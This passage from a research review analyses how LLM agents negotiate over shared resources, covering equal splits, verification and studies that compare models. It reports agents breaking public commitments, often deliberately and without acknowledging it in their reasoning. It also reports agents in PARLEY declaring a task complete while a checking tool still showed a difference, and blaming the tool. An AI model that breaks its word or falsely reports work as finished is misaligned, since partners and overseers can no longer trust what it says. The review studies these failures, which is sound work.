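Yao and colleagues do not define "suboptimal" for this measure, and they use the word inconsistently elsewhere. Their breakdown of the judge's labels by outcome treats "suboptimal" and "overdrawn" as separate categories, but their analysis of repeated allocations refers to rounds that were "suboptimal and non-overdrawn", which would be redundant if "suboptimal" already excluded overdraws. They also describe an equal division as "safe", which fits only rounds without an overdraw. If both agents order all ten units of stone, their purchases are identical, but that is not an equal split in the ordinary sense. Excluding overdraws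 therefore seems more sensible, though the paper does not confirm it.

Another problem is that identical purchases can be a coincidence. In one published scenario with a ratio of 1.0, the pool holds six units of gold. Each agent can earn its maximum of 10 points, one with three gold and one wood, the other with three gold and three stone. Each buys three gold because its project needs exactly three. Under the measure, this counts as an equal split, but not a perfunctory one, because the outcome is optimal.

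Coincidences can also produce false cases of perfunctory fairness. In the earlier wood, stone and gold scenario, each agent's best project needs three units of stone. If each agent cautiously buys only enough stone for one run, they leave four units in the pool and earn 18 of a possible 29 points. This round would count as perfunctory fairness even if neither agent had thought about dividing the stone equally.

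Because the measure ignores language, it also misses many rounds in which agents appealed to fairness. An agent may propose six units for itself and four for its partner "as a compromise" and waste value, but the measure does not count the round because the purchases differ. The published totals imply that at least 142 of the 502 rounds with appeals had unequal purchases. This minimum assumes that every round with identical purchases also contained an appeal. Yao and colleagues do not report how often the two occurred together, so the true number could be much higher.

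The measure probably captures some real shortcuts, since the rate fell sharply when the researchers showed agents each other's projects. But 6.1% is best read as the share of rounds with identical purchases and a suboptimal outcome, which could be higher or lower than the share in which agents settled for a poor plan because it sounded fair.

### Combining language, purchases, efficiency and verification

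The judge is instructed to make the fuller comparison described earlier, which also includes fairness language and verification. Verification here means that, before submitting the plan, the parties check that all of it is feasible, that it serves both their needs and that they understand it the same way. The published measure, however, uses only the purchases and the outcome. Yao and colleagues report fairness language separately, and none of their eight labels records verification.

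With a label for verification, every round would fall into one of eight groups:

| Fairness appeal | Optimal | Verified | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The agents checked a plan they called fair, and it was the best available |
| Yes | Yes | No | The plan they called fair happened to be the best one |
| Yes | No | Yes | They knowingly gave up some value for equality, or made a mistake in checking |
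| Yes | No | No | They may have accepted the plan because it sounded fair |
| No | Yes | Yes | They found the best plan by comparing their needs |
| No | Yes | No | They guessed well or repeated a plan that had worked |
| No | No | Yes | One agent held out for more, or they overlooked a better plan |
| No | No | No | They failed to coordinate for some other reason |

Only the fourth group fits the idea of perfunctory fairness, and the agents' purchases would help confirm it. If the agents bought equal amounts after calling an even split fair, the plan probably came from the appeal. If one of them ignored the agreement and ordered more, the failure was in carrying out the plan.

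The published figures give totals for pairs of these groups but not for each group. About 179 rounds had an appeal and an optimal outcome, and 323 had an appeal and missed the optimum. Without an appeal, about 1,324 were optimal and 1,054 were not. How the agents' checking divides these totals could change the conclusion completely, as two invented cases show:

| | Case A, with appeal | Case A, without appeal | Case B, with appeal | Case B, without appeal |
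|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds verified | 11% | 51% | 40% | 40% |
| Optimal when verified | 80% | 80% | 50% | 75% |
| Optimal when not verified | 30% | 30% | 26% | 43% |
| Optimal overall | 36% | 56% | 36% | 56% |

Both cases match the estimates for the real game. In Case A, rounds with appeals do worse only because agents rarely check their plans in those rounds. Appeals make no difference when the amount of checking is the same, although they might still do harm by discouraging agents from checking. In Case B, agents check equally often with or without appeals, but rounds with appeals do worse whether or not the agents check. If agents checked every plan and these rates held, the gap would close in Case A. In Case B, both kinds of round would reach the optimum more often, but the gap would widen from 20 to 25 percentage points.

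Researchers would still need to account for conflict, the models and the round number. The study's three ratios, six pairings and four rounds make 72 combinations, so the 502 appeals average only about seven per combination, before dividing them by outcome and verification. A statistical model that estimates the effects of all these factors together would be more reliable than 72 small tables. It should also allow for rounds from the same game being related.

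In the third group, two agents may check every option, understand that 27 and 2 points would give the highest total, and still choose 18 and 9. Their plan is suboptimal but not perfunctory. A yes-or-no label for optimality cannot show how much value they gave up or how much equality they gained.

### Scoring efficiency and equality separately

Two recent benchmarks for negotiating agents offer ways to measure these things. *From Chats to Markets* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) introduces AgenticPay, a set of 160 simulated deals such as flat rentals and online purchases. The buyer and seller negotiate a price and other terms, such as the length of a lease. Raising the price only moves value from the buyer to the seller, but adjusting a term that matters more to one side can increase the total value of the deal.

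Liu and colleagues divide each side's gain by the largest total gain available. If the buyer's result is *b* and the seller's is *s*, then *b* + *s* is the efficiency of the deal. Their headline score, however, combines efficiency with equality. For a deal in the first round it is:

Score = 20 + 80 × (4 × *b* × *s*)

The part in brackets is the Nash product, scaled so that its highest value is 1. Later deals score slightly less. A single score of this kind can hide what went wrong:

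| Buyer's gain | Seller's gain | Efficiency | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 100% | 100 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 100% | 49 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 60% | 49 |

The second deal wastes nothing but is very unequal, while the third is equal but wastes 40% of the value. An agent that relies on perfunctory equal splits would produce deals like the third. From the score alone, we could not tell this agent from one that takes nearly everything.

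For this reason, the separate results that Liu and colleagues report are more useful here. They count a deal as efficient if it comes within 0.05 of the maximum total, and as fair and efficient if the product of the two gains is also at least 0.20. This definition of fairness is generous, since a fully efficient deal can give one side 72% of the gain and still pass. Even so, no model met both conditions in more than 8.9% of its deals. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made efficient deals most often, in 21.2% of cases, but only 8.5% of its deals were both efficient and fair. GPT-5.4 made fewer efficient deals (14.5%) but almost as many that were both (8.1%).

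They also report the average gain of whichever side did worse. The open models Qwen3-VL-32B and InternVL3-38B were nearly tied on this measure, at 0.083 and 0.085. But Qwen's deals produced a higher total, 0.35 compared with 0.29, and almost all of the extra value went to the side that did better.

*PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) measures efficiency separately from how the parties divide the gains. Both measures are based on each party's gain over what it could get by walking away. Efficiency is the sum of these gains divided by the largest possible sum, and each party's share is its own gain divided by the sum the parties actually achieved. Suppose a seller could earn 60 elsewhere and a buyer 20, and they agree on a deal worth 80 to the seller and 40 to the buyer. Their payoffs differ, but each gains 20, so each has a 50% share.

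Efficiency and the parties' shares can give very different impressions of the same negotiators. In a job negotiation with several issues, 23 pairs of business students averaged 87.4% efficiency, while two copies of GPT-5 averaged 96.0% and two copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 75.4%. In a separate negotiation over the price of a property, every deal had the same total value, so deals differed in the parties' shares but not in efficiency. GPT-5 took an average share of 60.3% when it bargained with students.

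Neither benchmark records whether the agents appealed to fairness, but the same scores could be added to the shared-pool transcripts. An overdraw yields no reward there, so each agent's reward can serve as its gain. The table applies the two measures to possible plans in two of the published scenarios, both with a ratio of 0.53. The highest joint reward is 19 in Scenario 1 and 21 in Scenario 2.

| Plan | Rewards | Efficiency | Smaller share of the total |
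|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario 1: five stone each, plus the wood each needs | 9 and 9 | 95% | 50% |
| Scenario 1: an optimal plan | 12 and 7 | 100% | 37% |
| Scenario 1: the other optimal plan | 1 and 18 | 100% | 5% |
| Scenario 2: five wood each and nothing else | 8 and 10 | 86% | 44% |
| Scenario 2: five wood each, plus three gold for the first agent | 11 and 10 | 100% | 48% |

Under the published measure, the plan that gives each agent 9 points counts as perfunctory fairness, because the agents buy the same amount of stone and miss the optimum. Their total is one point below the optimum, but neither agent ends up with only 7 points or 1. Many people would consider that a good trade-off if the agents had compared the alternatives.

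Buying five wood each and nothing else also counts as perfunctory fairness, and the label is better justified here because the first agent could add three units of gold and earn three more points without taking anything from its partner. With or without the gold, the plan divides the wood equally, so an agent could call it fair either way. The agents would notice the difference only if they considered everything each of them was going to buy.

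## Checking the full allocation and carrying it out

An agreement on "five stone each" is an incomplete allocation because it leaves out every other resource. Suppose a pool holds 10 stone and 10 wood, and two agents have the same two projects. One project needs five stone and six wood and is worth 10 points. The other needs five stone and four wood and is worth 8. One agent proposes five stone each as fair, the other agrees, and neither mentions wood. Each then orders five stone and six wood for the 10-point project. The stone orders total 10, but the wood orders total 12, so both agents get nothing.

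The result depends entirely on the resource they did not discuss:

| Stone | Wood | Rewards | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 6 and 6 | 0 and 0 | 0% |
| 5 and 5 | 5 and 5 | 8 and 8 | 89% |
| 5 and 5 | 6 and 4 | 10 and 8 | 100% |

Halving the wood as well would have avoided the overdraw, but each agent would have had one unit too few for the better project and one more than it needed for the other project.

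### Five checks

Yao and colleagues do not define verification, but in this game it comes down to five checks:

1. The agents' combined demand for every resource is within the supply.
2. Each agent can afford its share and complete a project with it.
3. The agents have compared the plan with at least one other division.
4. Both agents have stated the same full allocation.
5. The orders they submit match that allocation.

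The agreement on stone meets the first check for stone but settles nothing else. The second check has two parts, whether an agent can afford its share and whether the share is useful to it, because a share can pass one and fail the other. Six units of gold cost 18, an agent's whole budget, so an agent cannot accept six gold and three stone. It also cannot accept a mix of all three resources, because it may buy only two.

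| Check | What the transcript can show | What needs the game's data |
|---|---|---|
| Demand is within supply | Whether the agents added up every resource | The supply of each resource |
| Shares are affordable and useful | Whether each agent tested its share | Prices, budgets and both agents' real projects |
| Alternatives compared | Which other divisions the agents discussed | Whether any of them was better |
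| Same full allocation stated | Whether both versions are complete and identical | Nothing |
| Orders match | What the agents agreed | What they ordered |

A transcript alone can therefore settle the third and fourth checks, but only if it includes the agents' private reasoning. An agent may compare several divisions in its private reasoning and then write only "I accept". A researcher who reads only the public messages would miss the comparison, and so would the agent's partner.

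Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, treat "mutual verification" as a negotiating tactic and label it in transcripts. Their agents trade coloured chips to cross a board. In one negotiation, a Llama agent worked through an offer of three red chips and noticed that its partner had none to give. This is the second check, and it revealed the problem before anyone had accepted the offer.

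The fourth check is harder than it looks, because two agents can use the same words for different things. In the shared-pool game, both agents' projects are named project_a, project_b and project_c, but the contents differ. In one round that Yao and colleagues print, one agent insisted that project_c needed two stone, while the other insisted that it needed five gold and one wood. Each described its own project correctly and assumed that both had the same list. If they had agreed that one of them would "run project_c", they would have had different orders in mind. Stating quantities is therefore safer than naming projects. *From Apology to Action* (2026) reports a similar confusion in a simpler game, where a Claude agent described both players choosing Option A as cooperation, although Option A meant defecting.

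### Disclose, propose, confirm

The three-message minimum for the shared-pool game comes from a way of classifying conversations introduced in *MT-PingEval* (Eisenstein, Huot and colleagues, 2026). A game is level-*k* interactive if *k* messages of limited length are enough for a player to reach a given expected score. At level 0 a player can answer alone, and at level 1 it needs one message from its partner.

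Yao and colleagues place their game at level 3. In the stone and wood case, the first agent would disclose its two projects. The second would see that each agent wants six wood but only ten are available, and would propose a full plan, such as five stone and six wood for itself and five stone and four wood for its partner. The first would check this plan against its projects and either confirm it or make a counteroffer.

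Eisenstein and colleagues' scheme assumes that the players share a goal and that only one has to answer. If the two agents here shared a goal, two messages could be enough. One agent would disclose its projects honestly, the other would work out the best plan and announce it, and both would follow it. A third message is necessary because each agent has its own reward and may refuse the plan. The proposer does not know which plan to order for until its partner replies.

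A fairness appeal can end the conversation before this sequence is complete. If one agent opens with "Let's take five stone each, that's fair" and the other replies "Agreed", they have a proposal and a confirmation but no disclosure. This can easily happen with an equal split because an agent can propose one without knowing anything about its partner's needs. An appeal can also cut off the last step if one agent discloses its projects and the other replies that an even split would be fair and submits its order in the same message, leaving the first no chance to object.

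Language models also stop early when fairness is not at issue. Eisenstein and colleagues gave pairs of agents a fixed number of words, split over two, four, eight or 16 turns. When one agent had to identify a picture from the other's description, all five models did worse with more turns, mainly because they left many turns unused. The extra turns need not have hurt, because agents can always spread a two-turn conversation over 16. With 16 turns for matching photographs, Gemini 2.5 Pro used fewer than four on average, even though the researchers had written the instructions to discourage stopping before it was sure. These agents shared a goal, so they were not holding anything back as a bargaining tactic.

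However, agents can talk longer without verifying the allocation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 used up its messages in the shared-pool game more often than the other two models, yet when it played itself, it missed the optimum more often than GPT-5 Mini did.

A confirmation is also weak evidence if the agent would have confirmed anything. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) describes dialogues in which the proposer confirmed its own plan and the partner never worked through it. In an example from *PARLEY* (2026), two agents had to make their grids identical. When a checking tool reported one remaining difference, both agents declared that the grids matched perfectly, blamed an error in the tool, and finished the task.

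### When agents break their commitments

A complete and well-checked plan can still fail at the fifth check, a failure Yao and colleagues call agreement abandonment. The judge applied this label when an agent publicly committed to an action, then did something materially different without first withdrawing or renegotiating the commitment. The partner didn't have to accept anything, but the statement had to be specific enough to rely on. "I'm leaning toward focusing on stone" counts, but "I might take wood" usually does not.

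| Rounds | Share with a broken commitment |
|---|---|
| All | 17.1% |
| Optimal | 7.4% |
| Suboptimal, no overdraw | 20.8% |
| Overdrawn | 41.7% |

Combined with the earlier estimates of how many rounds had each outcome, these rates imply that about 38% of rounds with a broken commitment were overdrawn, compared with 11% of other rounds. Roughly a quarter of rounds with a broken commitment still reached the optimum, so some broken commitments did no harm.

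The judge agreed with human labels about as well on this label as on fairness appeals (kappa = 0.63). In the 40 rounds that people also labelled, it found slightly more cases than they did (22.5% against 20%). But as with fairness appeals, knowing which rounds had failed may have influenced the judge. Fairness appeals were also more common in overdrawn rounds than in optimal ones, but Yao and colleagues do not report how often an appeal and a broken commitment occurred together.

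In the other 58.3% of overdrawn rounds, the judge found no broken commitment. If two agents state a full allocation that fits the supply and then order exactly that, they cannot overdraw. So unless the judge missed something, the agents in these rounds never agreed on such an allocation. Some of these rounds may have resembled the stone and wood case, where both agents kept the only promise they had made.

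Showing agents each other's projects did little to stop them breaking commitments. Yao and colleagues ran 120 further games between Qwen 3.5 Flash and GPT-5 Mini in which both agents could see each other's projects from the start. The share of rounds in which the agents had incompatible beliefs about the task fell from 37.5% to 1.0%, but the share with a broken commitment fell only from 14.8% to 13.8%.

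### An agreed split and an order for all the wood

One published round shows, almost step by step, how a commitment failed. Agent A's best project needed five stone and one wood, Agent B's needed one stone and five wood, and each project was worth 9 points. Agent A first proposed that each agent get five stone.

B worked out in its private notes that it would waste four of its five stone under the equal split. It proposed taking two stone and eight wood, leaving A with eight stone and two wood, and asked whether this would suit A's projects. B had compared the equal split with an alternative, taking into account both resources they needed.

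A, played by GPT-5 Mini, also checked the plan privately. It calculated that its share would cost 14 of its budget of 18, that it would buy only two types of resource, and that the totals matched the supply. It then accepted the plan publicly, restated its own share, asked B to confirm and submitted its order. The plan would have earned the pair 18 of a possible 19 points.

| | Stone for A | Wood for A | Stone for B | Wood for B | Rewards |
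|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed | 8 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 9 and 9 |
| Ordered | 8 | 2 | 2 | 10 | 0 and 0 |

Because A had already ordered, B could no longer reply and had to order too. B began its notes with "I need to decide quickly" and went through its projects again from the beginning. It realised that two stone and ten wood would let it run its best project twice for 18 points, and ordered them. Together, A and B ordered 12 wood.

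Yao and colleagues call this "proposer amnesia" and say that B's final notes contain no reference to the agreement, which is slightly too strong. B assumed that A had taken "around 5-8 stone as discussed" and ordered exactly the two stone it had proposed for itself, but it left out A's two wood. B had no selfish reason to break this part of the agreement, because A had already ordered two wood, so B's order for ten was certain to overdraw the pool and lose B its own 9 points. Forgetting is therefore a better explanation than exploitation, although a model's written reasoning is not a reliable record of why it acts.

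In a second published round, Qwen 3.5 Flash proposed to take six stone and some gold and leave its partner, Claude Sonnet 4.5, four stone and the wood. Claude confirmed that the stone came to exactly ten, wrote "Let's lock this in!" and placed its order. Qwen then calculated that ten stone would earn it 27 points, announced that it was taking all ten, and said Claude could focus on wood "and the remaining stone", though none remained. The orders totalled 14 stone, and both agents got nothing. Qwen had not forgotten the plan and did announce the change, but Claude had already ordered and could not respond.

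In both rounds, one agent ordered first and the other then recalculated its own best purchase. Yao and colleagues suggest that, before they order, agents get help keeping their commitments, but they did not test this. A simple version would be to repeat the agreed quantities in the message that asks for the order.

### Planned and unplanned departures

Agents in other games often break their word on purpose. In *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), groups of five agents played six games for ten rounds each. In every round, each agent wrote a private plan, announced an action publicly and then acted. The models were GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.6. In the conditions where agents departed from their announcements most often, over 90% of the departures were already in their private plans.

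But each model's honesty varied widely between games. Claude Opus 4.6 kept every announcement in a game where the group's earnings depend on its least hard-working member, but broke 61.9% of its announcements in a game where one player has to make a sacrifice for everyone. GPT-5.2 also broke announcements in the second game, but it had planned only 4.5% of those breaches. When different models played together, some treated announcements as binding and others did not, which produced gaps in their earnings that lasted all ten rounds.

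In a companion paper, *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), Shi, Zhang and colleagues told nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 Mini, what they had publicly promised and then asked them to act. The models broke the promise in 56.6% of scenarios, and most of them usually didn't acknowledge doing so in their reasoning. This rate is not comparable with the 17.1% in the shared-pool game, because the researchers wrote the promises themselves and covered every possible combination of announcements, including many where the model gained by breaking its promise. Still, the missing acknowledgement resembles B's notes about the wood. An agent that recalculates its best action from scratch can break a promise without considering it.

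### Following the first proposal

Some agents commit to a plan before they know enough to judge it. Yao and colleagues found proposals that told the partner what to take, such as "you take four stone", in 12.9% of rounds. These proposals typically came in the first message, before either agent had disclosed anything. In the first round of games with fixed projects, partners followed 20.4% of these proposals exactly.

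Partners followed 12.2% of all these first-round proposals and reached an optimal result, and they followed another 8.2% without reaching one. About 60% of the followed proposals therefore led to an optimal result, which is no worse than the average for all rounds. The sample is also small, since the published percentages fit a total of 49 proposals, of which partners followed ten, six of them with an optimal result.

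Over all four rounds, the results depended on whether the projects changed:

| Games | Proposals followed exactly | Share of those with an optimal result |
|---|---|---|
| Projects stayed fixed | 32.4% | 52% |
| Projects changed every round | 35.3% | 41% |

Yao and colleagues conclude that following early proposals locks pairs into poor results more often than not. Their figures support this only for games with changing projects, where agents making early proposals could not use what they had learned in previous rounds. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted 44% of such proposals, Qwen 3.5 Flash 32% and GPT-5 Mini 21%.

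Most groups with a shared chat in the experiment by Gantner and colleagues also settled on the first proposal, but the group's total was the same however they divided the money, so accepting the first reasonable offer did not reduce that total. In the shared-pool game, accepting the first reasonable offer can leave both agents worse off than another plan would.

### Repeating a poor allocation

Agents may repeat an unchecked allocation in the next round. In games with fixed projects, Yao and colleagues found that agents almost never repeated an allocation after an overdraw (0.6% of cases). But in 339 rounds, agents avoided an overdraw and still missed the optimum, and after about 99 of these (29.2%), the pair repeated the allocation unchanged.

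The difference makes sense because an overdraw is obvious to both agents, but after a suboptimal round they see no sign that a better plan exists and would have to look for one.

| Suboptimal rounds without an overdraw | Repeated unchanged |
|---|---|
| All | 29.2% |
| Same partner throughout | 40.7% |
| One agent's memory wiped each round | 15.9% |
| Compatibility ratio of 0.5 | 28.3% |
| Compatibility ratio of 1.0 | 46.0% |

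At a ratio of 0.5, an agent may have a good reason to repeat a suboptimal plan, since the optimum might give it less. At 1.0, that reason no longer applies. If the pair misses the optimum, at least one agent is earning less than its individual maximum and can work this out from its own projects. Pairs still repeated nearly half of these suboptimal allocations. Qwen 3.5 Flash was especially prone to this, repeating 31 of 51 when it kept the same partner and 5 of 24 when one agent's memory was wiped. Showing agents each other's projects made repetition more common, so missing information cannot be the whole explanation.

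The third check is useful here because the agents can use it without knowing that anything is wrong. A pair that compares its last allocation with one alternative before reusing it might find the improvement.

### Making agreements checkable by machine

Some of these checks are simple enough for a program to carry out. The protocol that Albayaydh and Zhao proposed in August 2026 would add them to Agent2Agent, a standard that Google introduced to let agents from different organisations find each other and exchange tasks. Agent2Agent specifies how agents send messages but doesn't check whether the deals in them make sense.

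In their design, agents negotiate with three types of structured message. An offer contains a turn number, a deadline and the share of each resource that the sender would get. An acceptance must identify the offer it accepts, and a rejection must include a reason. A program checks each message before delivering it and returns any that break a hard rule, such as an offer made out of turn. If an agent's offer is worse for that agent than its last one, the program delivers the offer but flags it as a possible mistake.

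The first of the five checks is that the shares of each resource in the two agents' latest proposals may not add up to more than the whole. Taken literally, this rule would also block ordinary haggling, because an agent could not ask for 60% after the other had asked for 70%. Applying the rule only to the accepted offer would make more sense.

A format that required a figure for every resource would have exposed the missing wood in the stone and wood case. Linking each acceptance to a numbered offer would cover most of the fourth check. It would also catch a mistake from the researchers' trials, in which an agent added the word "ACCEPT" to its own counterproposal. The program cannot test whether a share is useful, because it does not know the agents' private values, and it does not make them compare alternatives. It also does not check what agents do after they agree, so B could still have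 placed the same order in the round with ten wood even if every message had passed.

The tests covered much less than the design. Albayaydh and Zhao tried the protocol on the two-resource negotiation described earlier, always with the same Llama model on both sides. These are the results for negotiations that ended in a recorded deal:

| Model | Condition | Average efficiency | Standard deviation, in percentage points |
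|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Free conversation | 75.3% | 10.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Fixed format | 75.8% | 15.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Fixed format and checks | 78.2% | 8.3 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Free conversation | 76.1% | 9.3 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Fixed format | 83.5% | 6.6 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Fixed format and checks | 82.8% | 5.8 |

Adding the checks made results more consistent for Llama 3.1 8B. Albayaydh and Zhao report the same effect for Llama 4 Scout, but with 30 trials per condition, a fall from 6.6 to 5.8 could easily be chance. The checks did not clearly raise average efficiency for either model. Every negotiation in the fixed format ended in a deal, but nearly all the free conversations did too, as the researchers found when they read the transcripts their software had counted as failures.

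They had also planned to pair different models, as would usually happen when agents come from different companies, but did not run those trials. A third task, in which three agents had to divide five jobs, produced one agreement in 24 attempts. Even with more agreements, the task could not have tested the protocol, because the software mistakenly gave the agents the same instructions in every condition.

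Wyse and colleagues tested automatic enforcement, which addresses the fifth check, in their chip-trading game. Six models each played against themselves on 80 boards. Without contracts, agents failed to honour 32% of their promises to give chips in return for a partner's move, by choice or because they had run out of chips. The failure rate ranged from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for a small Qwen model.

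In one version, a separate model turned the negotiated terms into a structured list of who would pay for which square. Both agents had to accept the list, and the game then made the payments automatically. Average joint reward rose from 77% to 89% of the maximum. In another version, the agreement stayed in ordinary language, and a judge model reread the conversation at every turn to decide whether the agreement covered a move. Joint reward was 75%, no better than with no contract.

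The ordinary-language contracts did worst on boards where each agent needed two chips from the other. Both agents finished in 46% of those games, compared with 61% without a contract and 79% with the structured list. Both kinds of contract covered only about 1.3 of the two chips each agent needed, so the agents still had to trade for the rest. With an ordinary-language contract they traded less, and they cited the contract as the reason in 94% of refusals, compared with 74% with the structured list. They treated a partial agreement as a complete one, like two agents that agree on how to divide the stone and forget the wood. Enforcing the contract does not solve this problem. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes a system that checks each of an agent's actions against a signed contract, and acknowledges that the system cannot repair a contract whose terms are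 wrong.

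## Why AI agents reach for equal splits

Agents in the shared-pool game may split resources equally because they know too little about each other to find a better division, or because an equal split saves them the work of finding one. They may also have learned, from human writing or later training, that equal shares are the proper proposal. More than one explanation can be true, but they call for different remedies. An agent that only lacks information should stop proposing wasteful splits once it has that information, whereas one that has learned to favour equal shares may continue.

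### Missing information

The first explanation can be tested with the 120 games (480 rounds) in which Qwen 3.5 Flash and GPT-5 Mini could see each other's projects. Yao and colleagues compared these games with the 120 that the same pair had played in the main study.

| | Projects private | Projects visible to both |
|---|---|---|
| Perfunctory fairness | 5.0% | 1.7% |
| Overdrawn rounds | 12.3% | 8.1% |
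| Average efficiency | 79.6% | 85.3% |
| Optimal rounds | 52.9% | 50.0% |
| Suboptimal rounds without an overdraw | 34.8% | 41.9% |
| Suboptimal allocations that the pair repeated | 23.1% | 46.7% |

The fifth row follows from the second and fourth. Perfunctory fairness, here meaning identical purchases with a suboptimal result, fell from about 24 rounds to 8. A drop that large is unlikely to be chance, even though rounds from the same game are related. Yao and colleagues explain that the loss from an equal split becomes visible when both agents can see how different their projects are.

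But the agents mostly replaced these splits with other suboptimal plans. They reached the optimum no more often than before, and suboptimal rounds without an overdraw became more common. About two thirds of the gain in efficiency came from avoiding overdraws. The fall in perfunctory fairness contributed little because it affected only 3.3% of rounds. A typical suboptimal round without an overdraw lost about a quarter of the possible value, so even making all the affected rounds optimal would have raised average efficiency by less than one percentage point.

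Yao and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is making and carrying out joint plans, since it persists when nothing is hidden. The results at a compatibility ratio of 1.0 support this, because the share of optimal rounds fell from 69.4% to 64.4% even though both agents could get their maximum.

Where interests conflict, agents may also miss the optimum because one of them would get less from it. At a ratio of 0.5, pairs that kept the same partner and could see all the projects averaged 89.0% efficiency but reached the optimum in only 23.8% of rounds. Their suboptimal rounds without an overdraw must therefore have averaged about 90% efficiency. Plans like the 18 and 9 points in the earlier stone example would produce this pattern, and the agent that would get only 2 points at the optimum has good reason to stick to them.

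The paper also leaves unclear how much the agents knew about each other's rewards. It describes the project specifications as complete, but reports 12 further games that "additionally exposed each agent's reward function". Pairs in those games reached the optimum in 64.6% of rounds (31 of 48). If the agents in the larger experiment saw each project's requirements but not its reward, they could tell that five units were useless to one of them, but not which plan had the highest total. That would explain why equal splits became rarer while optimal rounds did not become more common.

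The choice of models also limits the result. Yao and colleagues say they picked this pair because it was the least efficient mixed pair at a ratio of 0.5, with an efficiency of 74.0%, but they report a lower figure, 63.8%, for Qwen 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude Sonnet 4.5 would have been the most informative model to test because it made identical purchases most often in the main study. They also do not report how often the agents appealed to fairness when the projects were visible, so the agents may have talked about fairness just as much while buying different amounts.

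Missing information therefore seems to account for many of this pair's wasteful equal splits. But showing the agents each other's projects also saved them the trouble of asking and removed any doubt about whether the answer was a bluff. So the result is also what one would expect if agents had been splitting equally to save effort.

### Saved effort

In the ordinary games, each agent could use up to five messages to ask about the other's projects. Yao and colleagues argue that an equal split let the agents avoid this work. They draw on the psychologist Herbert Clark's principle of least collaborative effort, which holds that people in conversation try to minimise their combined work. Saying "pass me the red folder" takes a few more words than "pass me that thing", but it takes less work overall because the listener, who may otherwise have to ask which thing, already knows.

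An agent can propose "Five each, that's fair" in one short message, and its partner can accept with one word. Describing three projects takes longer and leaves the partner arithmetic to do. Yao and colleagues describe perfunctory fairness as a way to minimise individual effort at the expense of the joint effort the task needs. They add that an equal division is socially acceptable, so proposing one is unlikely to cause friction.

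The analogy with people is imperfect because talking takes a person time and attention, while these agents do not tire and the game did not charge them for messages. If they save effort, they probably learned the habit from text written by people or from training that rewarded brief answers, which would make the effort explanation partly an explanation about learning.

The amount each model wrote gives some support to the idea. The table shows this amount in tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write.

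| Model | Tokens written per agent in each round | Share of tokens in private reasoning | Rounds with identical purchases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2,010 | 71% | 15.9% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 2,806 | 78% | 12.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 3,190 | 80% | 10.7% |

The less a model wrote, the more often it bought the same amount as its partner. But with only three models, the rankings would match this way by chance one time in six, and different companies' models divide text into tokens differently, so their token counts aren't directly comparable. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the model most likely to use all its messages, so if it saved effort, it did so by reasoning less rather than by ending the conversation early.

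Two small trials tested whether instructions could change the agents' behaviour. Both used Qwen 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at a ratio of 0.5. In one, each agent had instructions to begin every round by sharing its project details and asking for the other's. Over 20 games, overdraws fell from 28.7% to 17.5% of rounds, and optimal rounds rose from 20.7% to 28.8%. In the other, each agent was to reason about its partner's goals and the projects the partner might be trying to run. Optimal rounds fell to 16.3%.

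Yao and colleagues suggest that the second instruction made the agents overthink and distracted them from their own plans. Another possibility is that agents end up guessing when they reason about a partner without asking any questions. Both trials are too small to settle this. Twenty games contain 80 rounds, so about 23 rounds were optimal with the first instruction and 13 with the second, compared with about 17 expected under the ordinary instructions. Neither difference from the ordinary rate is clearly larger than chance would produce. Yao and colleagues do not report equal splits for these trials, so the results show only that asking for disclosure may help pairs coordinate.

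### What models offer in the ultimatum game

If models have learned a norm of equal sharing, they should follow it in games where information and effort hardly matter. The ultimatum game is a good test because it takes one decision and everyone knows what the money is worth. One player proposes how to divide a sum, and the other either accepts or rejects the offer, in which case both get nothing. A proposer who cares only about money, and expects the same of the other player, should offer almost nothing. But people typically offer 40% to 50%, most often an even split.

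In *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) tested six models on this game with sums of $10, $100, $1,000 and $10,000. The model either played for itself or advised a person, and the other player was either a person or an AI. They repeated each combination at least 50 times, starting afresh each time. They asked separately for the smallest share the model would accept, or advise a person to accept.

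| Model | Average offer | Smallest acceptable share, on average |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 7.5% | 0.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.2% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek R1 32B | 33.1% | 16.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.1% | 10.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 62.3% | 46.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.9% | 36.3% |

These averages do not suggest that the models share a norm of equal division. Two models offered well over half, and three offered a third or less. Llama 3.3 70B's average is close to an even split only because it combines extremes. Araujo and Uhlig estimate by regression that, with $10 at stake, it offered everything when it played for itself against another AI, but only about 10% when it advised a person who faced an AI.

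Offers also varied with the amount of money, which should not matter to someone who thinks half is fair. For every tenfold increase in the sum, the average offer fell by 13 percentage points for Llama 3.2 3B and by 5 points for DeepSeek. It rose by almost 6 points for Gemma and hardly changed for GPT-5 Mini.

GPT-5 Mini's result is the most useful here because the same model also played the shared-pool game, where it matched its partner's purchase in about a tenth of rounds. In the ultimatum game, it offered a thirteenth of the money on average and would have accepted almost nothing. A general preference for equal outcomes therefore seems a poor explanation for its equal splits. However, the ultimatum game appears in many economics textbooks, so GPT-5 Mini may have recognised it and given the standard theoretical answer.

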